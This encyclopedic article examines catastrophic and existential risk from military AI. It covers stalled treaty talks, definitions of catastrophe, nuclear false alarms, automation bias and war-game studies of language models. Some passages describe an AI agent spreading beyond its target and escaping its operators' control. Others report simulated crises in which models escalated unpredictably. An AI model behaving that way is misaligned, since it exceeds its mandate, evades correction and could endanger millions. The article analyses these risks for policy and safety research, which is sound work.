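# Extreme and Existential Risk in Military AI Policy, and How Rival States Could Address It Without a Treaty

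## Military AI and the rules that now apply to it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to targeting, cyber operations and weapons. Ship-defence guns have automatically tracked and fired on incoming missiles since the 1980s. More recently, armed forces have begun buying the general-purpose models that companies build for the public. In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

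Most of the rules that states have written for military AI concern whether an attack is lawful and who is responsible for it. Some officials and researchers worry about much larger harms, such as a nuclear war that begins with a false warning or an AI system that its operators cannot stop. Their critics dispute whether military policy should plan for such outcomes. Those who worry about these outcomes also disagree among themselves about what rival states could do while no treaty binds them.

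### What armed forces use AI for

Much of the AI in military headquarters is decision support, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. It brings satellite images, drone video and other intelligence onto one map, marks possible targets, and helps staff match each one to an available weapon. NATO bought a version in 2025. An officer still approves the strike, but the value of that approval depends on how much time and other information the officer has.

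Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. It is hard to establish how many such weapons are in use. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that lock on to a target the pilot has picked and steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link. These drones are at most partly autonomous, because a person chose the target. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, with people still in control from a distance. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. Governments are preparing for wider use, and the Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command in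 October 2026.

The clearest public case of AI use in cyber operations is one Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This was espionage, but a military cyber unit needs the same skills: finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and moving through a network.

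AI enters nuclear forces through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state relies on to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping it subordinate to human authority. No state has disclosed giving an AI system authority over a launch. The Arms Control Association, a disarmament group in Washington, still worries in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that AI anywhere in these linked systems will make miscalculation more likely by weakening effective human control.

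### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to all of these uses when they form part of an armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions, whether or not AI helped plan the strike. States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review each new weapon for legality. The rules on attacks apply to each attack separately, so a lawful strike can still set off a larger war.

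The main attempt to add rules specific to AI has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members restrict particular weapons through separate protocols, which bind the states that accept them; one of them bans blinding lasers. They have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. Provisionally, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, the body in which the parties do their drafting.)

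Support for turning that draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. The Secretary-General, the Red Cross and the Pope all called for binding rules.

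Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. The number of other states supporting them depends on how support is defined. The figure in the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that were only open to negotiating one, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) shows. Reuters put the number at around 100. Supporters argued that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind.

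Russia responded that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other parties had to continue informally. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

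Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one party can stop a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how this affected the wording. The account is partisan in tone but precise about the drafts. By Thursday evening the operative words were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, with "consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to define. It became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol, and then much the same instrument without the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".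 Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions, and both had been removed by half past three.

The parties adopted a two-year mandate for the expert group to meet in 2027 and 2028 and "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. They will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is over, and each party will have a veto at that stage too.

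The treaty's supporters made the concessions because they had more to lose if the conference failed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico they feared being left without any process at all, whereas Russia could accept having no rule. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The Red Cross regretted the result, and Løvold thinks states serious about the matter must now go elsewhere. The new mandate supports modest optimism, since the experts are now to produce an instrument, whereas since 2023 they had worked on "a set of elements of an instrument." But neither side has changed its position on whether the instrument will be binding, which is the question that matters most to both.

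The Geneva talks have a narrow mandate, although ABC News reported that Pope Leo and many campaign groups framed them as an existential debate. The mandate covers only weapons that engage targets, with humanitarian law as the standard. Staff software, cyber operations and nuclear command fall outside it unless they form part of such a weapon. Even a binding protocol in 2028 would therefore leave most routes to a catastrophe unaddressed.

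### Voluntary principles and votes at the UN

Three other forums cover military AI as a whole, but none can make binding rules. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, testing, operator training, and oversight by senior officials where the consequences of an application could be serious. They also commit to building systems so that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The Declaration does not mention catastrophe, and this last commitment is the closest it comes to addressing loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly correct.

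The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same year. The summits bring governments together with companies, academics and campaigners, and each has ended with a document that states may endorse. More than 50 states endorsed the one from The Hague in 2023, including China and the United States. In Seoul in 2024, 61 did, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. By July, the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, including France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. The other six states with nuclear weapons, including the United States, China and Russia, are not on the list.

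At the summit, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans blamed a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries go without (Reuters, carried by Dawn). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, points to more immediate causes: the summit's delay, worsening relations between China and the United States, and a rift between Washington and Europe that included a dispute over Greenland.

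The A Coruña document, REAIM (2026), comes closest of these to addressing extreme risk. It lists "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" among the risks that need shared understanding. It also discusses advances in capability that may outpace methods of assurance, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", meaning systems that match or surpass people across most mental tasks. States that endorse it are to consider crisis-communication arrangements that could reduce unintended escalation, an idea the United States and China have pursued between themselves. However, the document does not define loss of control or mention mass casualties. The risk assessments it recommends cover "legal, humanitarian and operational risks", so an officer could complete one in good faith without considering whether a system might help start a nuclear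 war.

The word "nuclear" does not appear in it either. When the United States first published its Political Declaration, in February 2023, the text included a commitment to human control over all actions critical to nuclear use, but the version that other states endorsed from November 2023 does not. Almost the same wording returned the next year in the Seoul document, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, beside a paragraph on keeping AI from spreading weapons of mass destruction, and was then dropped again. According to the RSIS commentary, this is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why the summit did not adopt a stronger proposal, from REAIM's own expert commission, for a legally binding agreement on human control. It explains the loss of the softer wording less well, because the United States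 had accepted that wording in Seoul only seventeen months earlier. Several governments keep separate pledges on human control of nuclear weapons, so the omission did not release anyone from a promise.

All 193 UN member states can vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are only recommendations. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored two on military AI, in 2024 and 2025. The first led to a Secretary-General's report compiling states' views, and the second called for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. A third, Resolution 80/23 of 2025, covers the use of AI in nuclear command and is the only text from any of these forums devoted to a way military AI could cause a catastrophe. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

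The Assembly has an advantage over the CCW because no single state can block it. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and it can open treaty talks by majority vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In 2017 a conference it had convened adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A majority can write a treaty on military AI in the same way, but it cannot make the states with the most advanced military AI sign.

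### The military exemption in civilian AI rules

Governments have done far more to address severe risks from civilian AI than from military AI. The problem with the civilian measures is their scope, as four texts show.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The accompanying code of practice covers loss of control and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a model to the European public must still assess that model, even if an army is also a customer, but the Act does not cover what the army then builds on it for its own use.

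The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI, but Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments a shared reading of the evidence, and limited it to the non-military domain. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for some thirty governments. The report does not formally exclude military AI, but none of its chapters deals with military use. They cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in general-purpose AI.

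These exclusions were made for legal and political reasons, not because military systems were found to be safer. In the European Union, national security is by treaty the sole responsibility of each member state. Elsewhere, negotiators exempted military systems so that defence ministries would not interfere in the talks. As an unplanned result, the bodies with a mandate to study extreme risks from AI do not cover military systems, and those with a mandate for military AI spend nearly all their effort on lawful targeting and human responsibility. Neither group gives much attention to the extreme risks of an army using a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to plan operations.

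### Nuclear treaties in 2026

For most of the past half-century, treaties limited the number of nuclear warheads ready to launch, and arguably the worst damage a military error could do. New START, signed in 2010, was the last such treaty between the United States and Russia. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections and regular data exchanges. The two sides paused on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted them, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the day the REAIM summit closed in A Coruña, and no agreement now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

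The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is much broader. Nearly every state belongs to it. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five it recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Members review the treaty about every five years and make decisions by consensus. *Envisioning Future Pathways for the Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* (2026), from the London think tank BASIC, reports that the 2005 conference failed, the 2010 conference agreed a 64-point action plan, and the next two ended with no outcome. The review in New York in spring 2026 also ended without consensus, the third in a row to do so. The treaty remains in force, including its inspections and its ban on new nuclear-armed states, but its members have not agreed on a new plan since 2010.

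## What counts as an extreme, catastrophic or existential risk in defence

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that would overwhelm a state or kill a very large number of people, but from which recovery would still be possible. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. "Extreme risk" covers both. These terms describe how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is.

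They also leave open how many deaths count as a "very large" number and what it takes to overwhelm a state. Writers on military AI have answered these questions differently, so an attack that kills tens of thousands of people can meet one definition of catastrophe and fall far short of another.

### Deaths, state capacity and kinds of war

The simplest threshold is a number of deaths. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) count an event, or a series of directly connected events, as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They wanted a number because weapons produce borderline cases, with projected deaths in the hundreds of thousands. They chose one within a range proposed earlier by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković,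 in which 10,000 deaths might not qualify but 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses would. The 2023 threshold has no economic equivalent, which matters for cyberattacks.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ranks crises by the response they require from a state. An emergency requires a local response and a disaster a regional one. A catastrophe causes large-scale loss of life or economic vitality and requires a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first either cannot manage the effects or mismanage them. An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. On this scale, the same event could be a disaster in a large, well-run country and a catastrophe in a small one. Mismanagement is part of the definition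 of a catastrophe, and CNAS considers China an unusually likely origin of AI catastrophes partly because its government has a record of mishandling crises and censoring news of accidents.

The third scale comes from a one-month RAND Europe study that the UK Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office commissioned in March 2024. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 54 officials and outside experts, and grades ten issues by the kind of conflict they could affect. An issue is "significant" if it could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile activity short of open war, "severe" if it could do so in a conventional war, and "catastrophic" if it has potential for "catastrophe or existential threat". The first two grades are clear enough for a defence planner to use, but the last is circular and doesn't distinguish the ruin of one country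 from the end of humanity.

Black and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of the ten issues was to cause harm. Multiplying probability by impact works only if planners trust both figures, and they found deep uncertainty about what AI would do. Where confidence is low, they recommend looking for the measures planners would regret least across a wide range of futures. A "catastrophic" grade in their table is therefore a reason to prepare, but it does not mean the harm is likely.

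CNAS would object to putting catastrophic and existential risks in one column. It complains that people use the two terms interchangeably, so that arguments about extinction draw attention away from dangers that security officials already recognise, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial collapse. It considers these dangers less speculative, and the AI capabilities behind them closer to development. Maas and colleagues argue that, by many people's ethical intuitions, it hardly matters whether a nuclear war that destroys civilisation is technically existential. That is a fair ethical point, but the distinction still helps in weighing evidence. The Cold War produced false warnings of nuclear attack that historians can study, whereas claims about extinction through AI rest much more on theory.

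Vague terms may also do harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety terms with ill-defined ones, and that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has helped to lower the safety standards that military AI must meet. Even someone who takes existential risk seriously could accept this as a reason to state a threshold and keep to it.

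### Cause, contributor, or obstacle to recovery

AI is a direct cause when an AI system does the damage itself, as a swarm of autonomous drones would. It is a contributor when it makes an existing danger more likely or worse. For example, a faulty warning system could help start a war that kills millions.

Most concern about military AI is about this contributing role. Maas and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, but that AI combined with nuclear weapons had a much higher potential to do so. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) likewise names the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk from AI in military decision-making.

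It is hard to measure how much a single piece of software adds to the risk of war. Suppose that a war would kill 100 million people, and that new software raises the probability of that war by one in ten thousand each year. The software then adds an expected 10,000 deaths a year, even though in almost every year the war doesn't happen. No test could detect a change that small, and a ministry could use the software for decades without learning whether it had made war more likely.

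AI can also hinder recovery. CNAS warns that AI tools can degrade the public information a state relies on in a crisis, which would make a catastrophe more likely and more severe. Maas and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons that damage the infrastructure a society needs to respond to another disaster. A catastrophic outcome becomes existential when recovery is impossible, so AI that prevents recovery could turn a catastrophe into an existential disaster without adding to the initial death toll.

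### Accident, misuse and competition

Analysts often divide the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically, usually with malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division leaves out harm that arises from competition even when every system works as designed. They call this structural risk.

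One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Their timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to start a war that few leaders wanted, even though the trains ran as planned. AI could have a similar effect if it made missiles and submarines easier to find. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive.

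Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate these cases by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and better access controls might stop a malicious user. But when the danger comes from competition, changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce the risk.

An event can belong to more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. Armed forces face stronger pressure of this kind. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary,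 expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A government acting alone cannot remove the pressure that its rivals create, though it can reduce accidents in its own forces.

### Four test cases

The table applies the three scales to four imagined events.

| Event | Role of AI | Maas and colleagues | CNAS | Black and colleagues |
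|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone swarm kills 50,000 people | Direct cause | Below the threshold | Probably catastrophic | Severe or catastrophic |
| A false warning leads to a nuclear exchange | Contributor | Catastrophic, unless very small | Catastrophic, possibly existential | Catastrophic |
| A military cyber agent spreads beyond its target | Direct cause | Below the threshold, unless a million people die | Anything from an emergency to a catastrophe | Any grade |
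| AI makes one regime permanently unremovable | Obstacle to recovery | Below the threshold, unless a million people die | No clear place | Unclear |

A drone swarm that killed 50,000 people would fall far short of the one million deaths that Maas and colleagues require. But almost any government would treat it as a catastrophe, and the toll would not be far below the at least 74,000 killed at Nagasaki. A larger swarm might kill a million. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which assumes that drones cost $100 each and half of them fail, then doubles the total to cover delivery. On those assumptions, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. By the same arithmetic, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, which many states could afford.

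The authors doubted that anyone could obtain so many armed drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the whole world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That argument is much weaker now that Ukraine alone builds millions of drones each year. Most of those still need a pilot, however, and an attacker would have to get two million of them within range of the victims. The authors also argued that states that want to kill on this scale already have other weapons for it, which is still true.

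All three scales can classify a nuclear exchange as a catastrophe, depending on its size. One modern warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a war that stopped after one or two might not reach a million deaths or affect several regions. The US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. Maas and colleagues cite research on a war between these extremes, in which about 100 weapons hit cities and industrial areas. Smoke from the fires would cut maize and wheat harvests in the United States and China by about 20 to 40 per cent for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind these estimates.

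Analysts disagree about whether even the largest nuclear war would be existential. Some expect that humanity would survive even if more than 99 per cent of people died. Others reply that the survivors might gradually die out, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects. A false warning that started such a war would be an accident, but competition between states could explain why leaders had so little time to check it.

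The cyber agent scenario has a close precedent that didn't involve AI. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) puts the damage at over $10 billion, compared with more than $10 trillion for the COVID-19 pandemic. NotPetya did about a thousandth of the damage that Bostrom and Ćirković's economic test requires. An AI agent that could find new flaws and adapt to defences might do far more. If it wrecked the world economy but killed fewer than a million people, it would count as a catastrophe under CNAS's definition but not under Maas and colleagues'.

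Whether such an agent would count as a case of "loss of control" depends on the definition. In the ordinary sense, operators lose control when an agent acts against their intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. The International AI Safety Report, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that engineers shut down after two weeks would not meet that definition, however much damage it had done.

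The definitions differ most over a regime that cannot be removed. A government could use AI to watch its population and to replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders, blocking the usual ways regimes fall. It might do this without killing many people, in which case a death count would miss the harm. The CNAS scale also fits poorly because it measures whether states can respond to a crisis, and here the harm comes from a state that is working well.

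If existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, a regime that ruled the whole world and could never be removed would be an existential catastrophe, though one that ruled a single country would not be, however terrible it might be for the people there. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop held by the Canadian think tank CIGI, avoids the question of whether global tyranny is existential by listing it separately from existential threats. The Federation of American Scientists describes harm by its magnitude, its duration and how deeply it reaches into political, economic and social systems, which suits this case better than a single threshold does. The weak point in the scenario is the assumption that the regime would be permanent, which nobody could confirm in advance.

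### Why weapons reviews leave these outcomes out

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Reviewers judge one weapon at a time, in its expected use. They ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They also ask whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, which is the closest they come to asking about scale.

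A reviewer who finds that a drone can reliably tell soldiers from civilians can approve it whether the army orders a hundred or a million. Maas and colleagues observe that the wider debate on autonomous weapons has also mostly concerned the weapons' qualities and legality, with little attention to how many people they could kill. Software that interprets radar data may never reach the reviewers, because a state may not regard it as a weapon or a means of warfare. The law of war does not cover a country's surveillance of its own population in peacetime. Reviewers are most likely to catch the cyber agent, since they would have to ask whether its users could limit its spread.

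Better reviewers would not close the whole gap. The Federation of American Scientists' policymaker briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* traces the risks of AI to interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. A review of one weapon covers only a small part of those interactions. Each state also reviews only its own weapons, and its lawyers do not have to estimate how a rival will respond to a new system or whether the two countries' systems together will leave their leaders less time to think.

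## How AI could make nuclear war more likely

For a nuclear war to start by mistake, a sensor or an analyst has to report an attack that isn't happening, the officers who check such reports have to believe it, and a leader has to order a launch before anyone finds the error. AI could make each of these failures more or less likely. It could also give a leader a military reason to strike first, by making a rival's nuclear weapons easier to find.

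Maas and colleagues list six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. A state could let software take launch decisions, or AI could leave human leaders with less time to take them. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids. It could spread false information during a crisis. Attackers could use it to break into nuclear networks. It could also weaken strategic stability more broadly, for example by helping one state track another's submarines. Most of these lead to escalation that neither side intends, but a state that could find its rival's submarines might start a war on purpose.

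### Automated launch

Few governments appear to want software that can launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The closest precedent for such software is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union deployed late in the Cold War. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors picked up signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A serious argument for Perimeter was that a leader who knew retaliation would follow in any case had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But simultaneous faults in the sensors and communications could have started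 a nuclear war.

Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow automated launch. It sees the risk in how military organisations absorb AI, which is harder to renounce. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes possible uses in early warning, surveillance, command networks and nuclear missiles, and in conventional weapons that could hit nuclear forces. In all of these, a person could still authorise every launch, but AI would change the evidence that person sees.

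### False alarms and what stopped them

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had leaked into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, although the president was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes.

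The following June a faulty computer chip caused another alert. Screens showed two missiles, then 220, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the error was visible on the displays, because the numbers changed without any pattern and different command posts saw different attacks. The sensors again detected no missiles.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss, because the sensor was wrong. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to advise his superiors and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system was also new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high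 clouds as missile exhaust.

A second source of evidence can make a warning of attack far more reliable. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. There will then be about 100 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm means roughly a 1 per cent chance that missiles are coming. If a second system has the same error rate but fails for unrelated reasons, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so when both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99 per cent. But if the two systems share a flaw, the same fault can trigger both, and the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

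The main danger in using AI to fuse intelligence is that it can hide disagreement between sensors. A model that merges satellite, radar and other data into one assessment may be more accurate than any single sensor on an ordinary day. But an officer who sees only the merged result cannot notice that the radar has detected nothing, and checks of that kind ended the American alerts. Such a model also has to learn from tests and simulations, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on. Maas and colleagues warn that extra automation, even when added for safety, can raise the overall risk by making a system more complex and less transparent.

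AI may also catch errors that people miss. Software could compare an apparent attack with stored exercises, which might have exposed the 1979 error in seconds. It could also predict when the sun, the clouds and a satellite will line up as they did in 1983. A state can get most of these benefits by running the AI beside its existing sensors as one more independent check, with the raw data still on the screen. But states will be tempted to use the AI as a replacement, because a commander under pressure would like one clear answer.

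### Whether people would overrule the software

Human approval protects against a machine's mistake only if people are willing to doubt the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, can lead people to act on a wrong alert or fail to act because no alert came. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings helped the failures spread.

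Trusting military software too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

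Horowitz and Kahn measured where people fall between these extremes by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most.

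Kahn and colleagues then gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft, then received advice and could change the answer. The civilians followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 per cent of the trials used to measure this. Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as civilians. They also responded to how well tested the source of the advice was, and hardly at all to whether it was human or machine.

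The paper interprets this as a sign that military education helps, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. Civilians identified only 52 per cent, which is close to chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

Conditions in the exercise also differed greatly from those in a warning centre. The cadets faced ten aircraft in about twelve minutes, with only a little course credit at stake, whereas a warning officer may see just one serious alarm in a whole career. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Petrov distrusted the satellites partly because they were new, and an officer might be less suspicious of an AI system that had been right every day for twenty years.

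### Less time to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. After officers have detected and assessed an attack, a president might have ten minutes or less to respond. AI could give the president more time by speeding up the assessment, but that time might be lost again, depending on what else AI speeds up.

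Conventional war is already moving faster. Kahn and colleagues report that the US 18th Airborne Corps, with the Maven system and about twenty people, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In its war with Iran, the United States reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but against a country that does, strikes at this pace could destroy radars and command posts that also serve its nuclear forces before its leaders worked out what the attacker was aiming at.

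AI may make nuclear war more likely even if it does not work. Leaders who believe that a rival's software lets it act within minutes may hurry to act first, and Maas and colleagues count this belief as a danger in itself. One remedy is a rule that leaders wait for confirmation, but they will follow it only if they expect their forces to survive the wait.

### Language models in simulated crises

A leader or an aide with ten minutes to decide might also ask a language model what to do. Since 2024, researchers have tested how these models behave when they play the leaders of countries in conflict. The results vary widely with the design of the experiment.

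In the best-known early test, run in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented countries, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts, all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. These models are now several generations old, so the study matters mostly for the questions it raised.

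*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) addressed one of those questions, whether people would have done any better, by comparing models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The game began with a US carrier group facing Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second move, an American AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. Of the 21 possible actions across the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Where they differed, the models were sometimes more aggressive, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. But all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

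The most worrying results involve how the models handled instructions. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included three presidential priorities: protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its decisions. The simulated discussions among players also showed what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement that might help a real team catch a bad idea.

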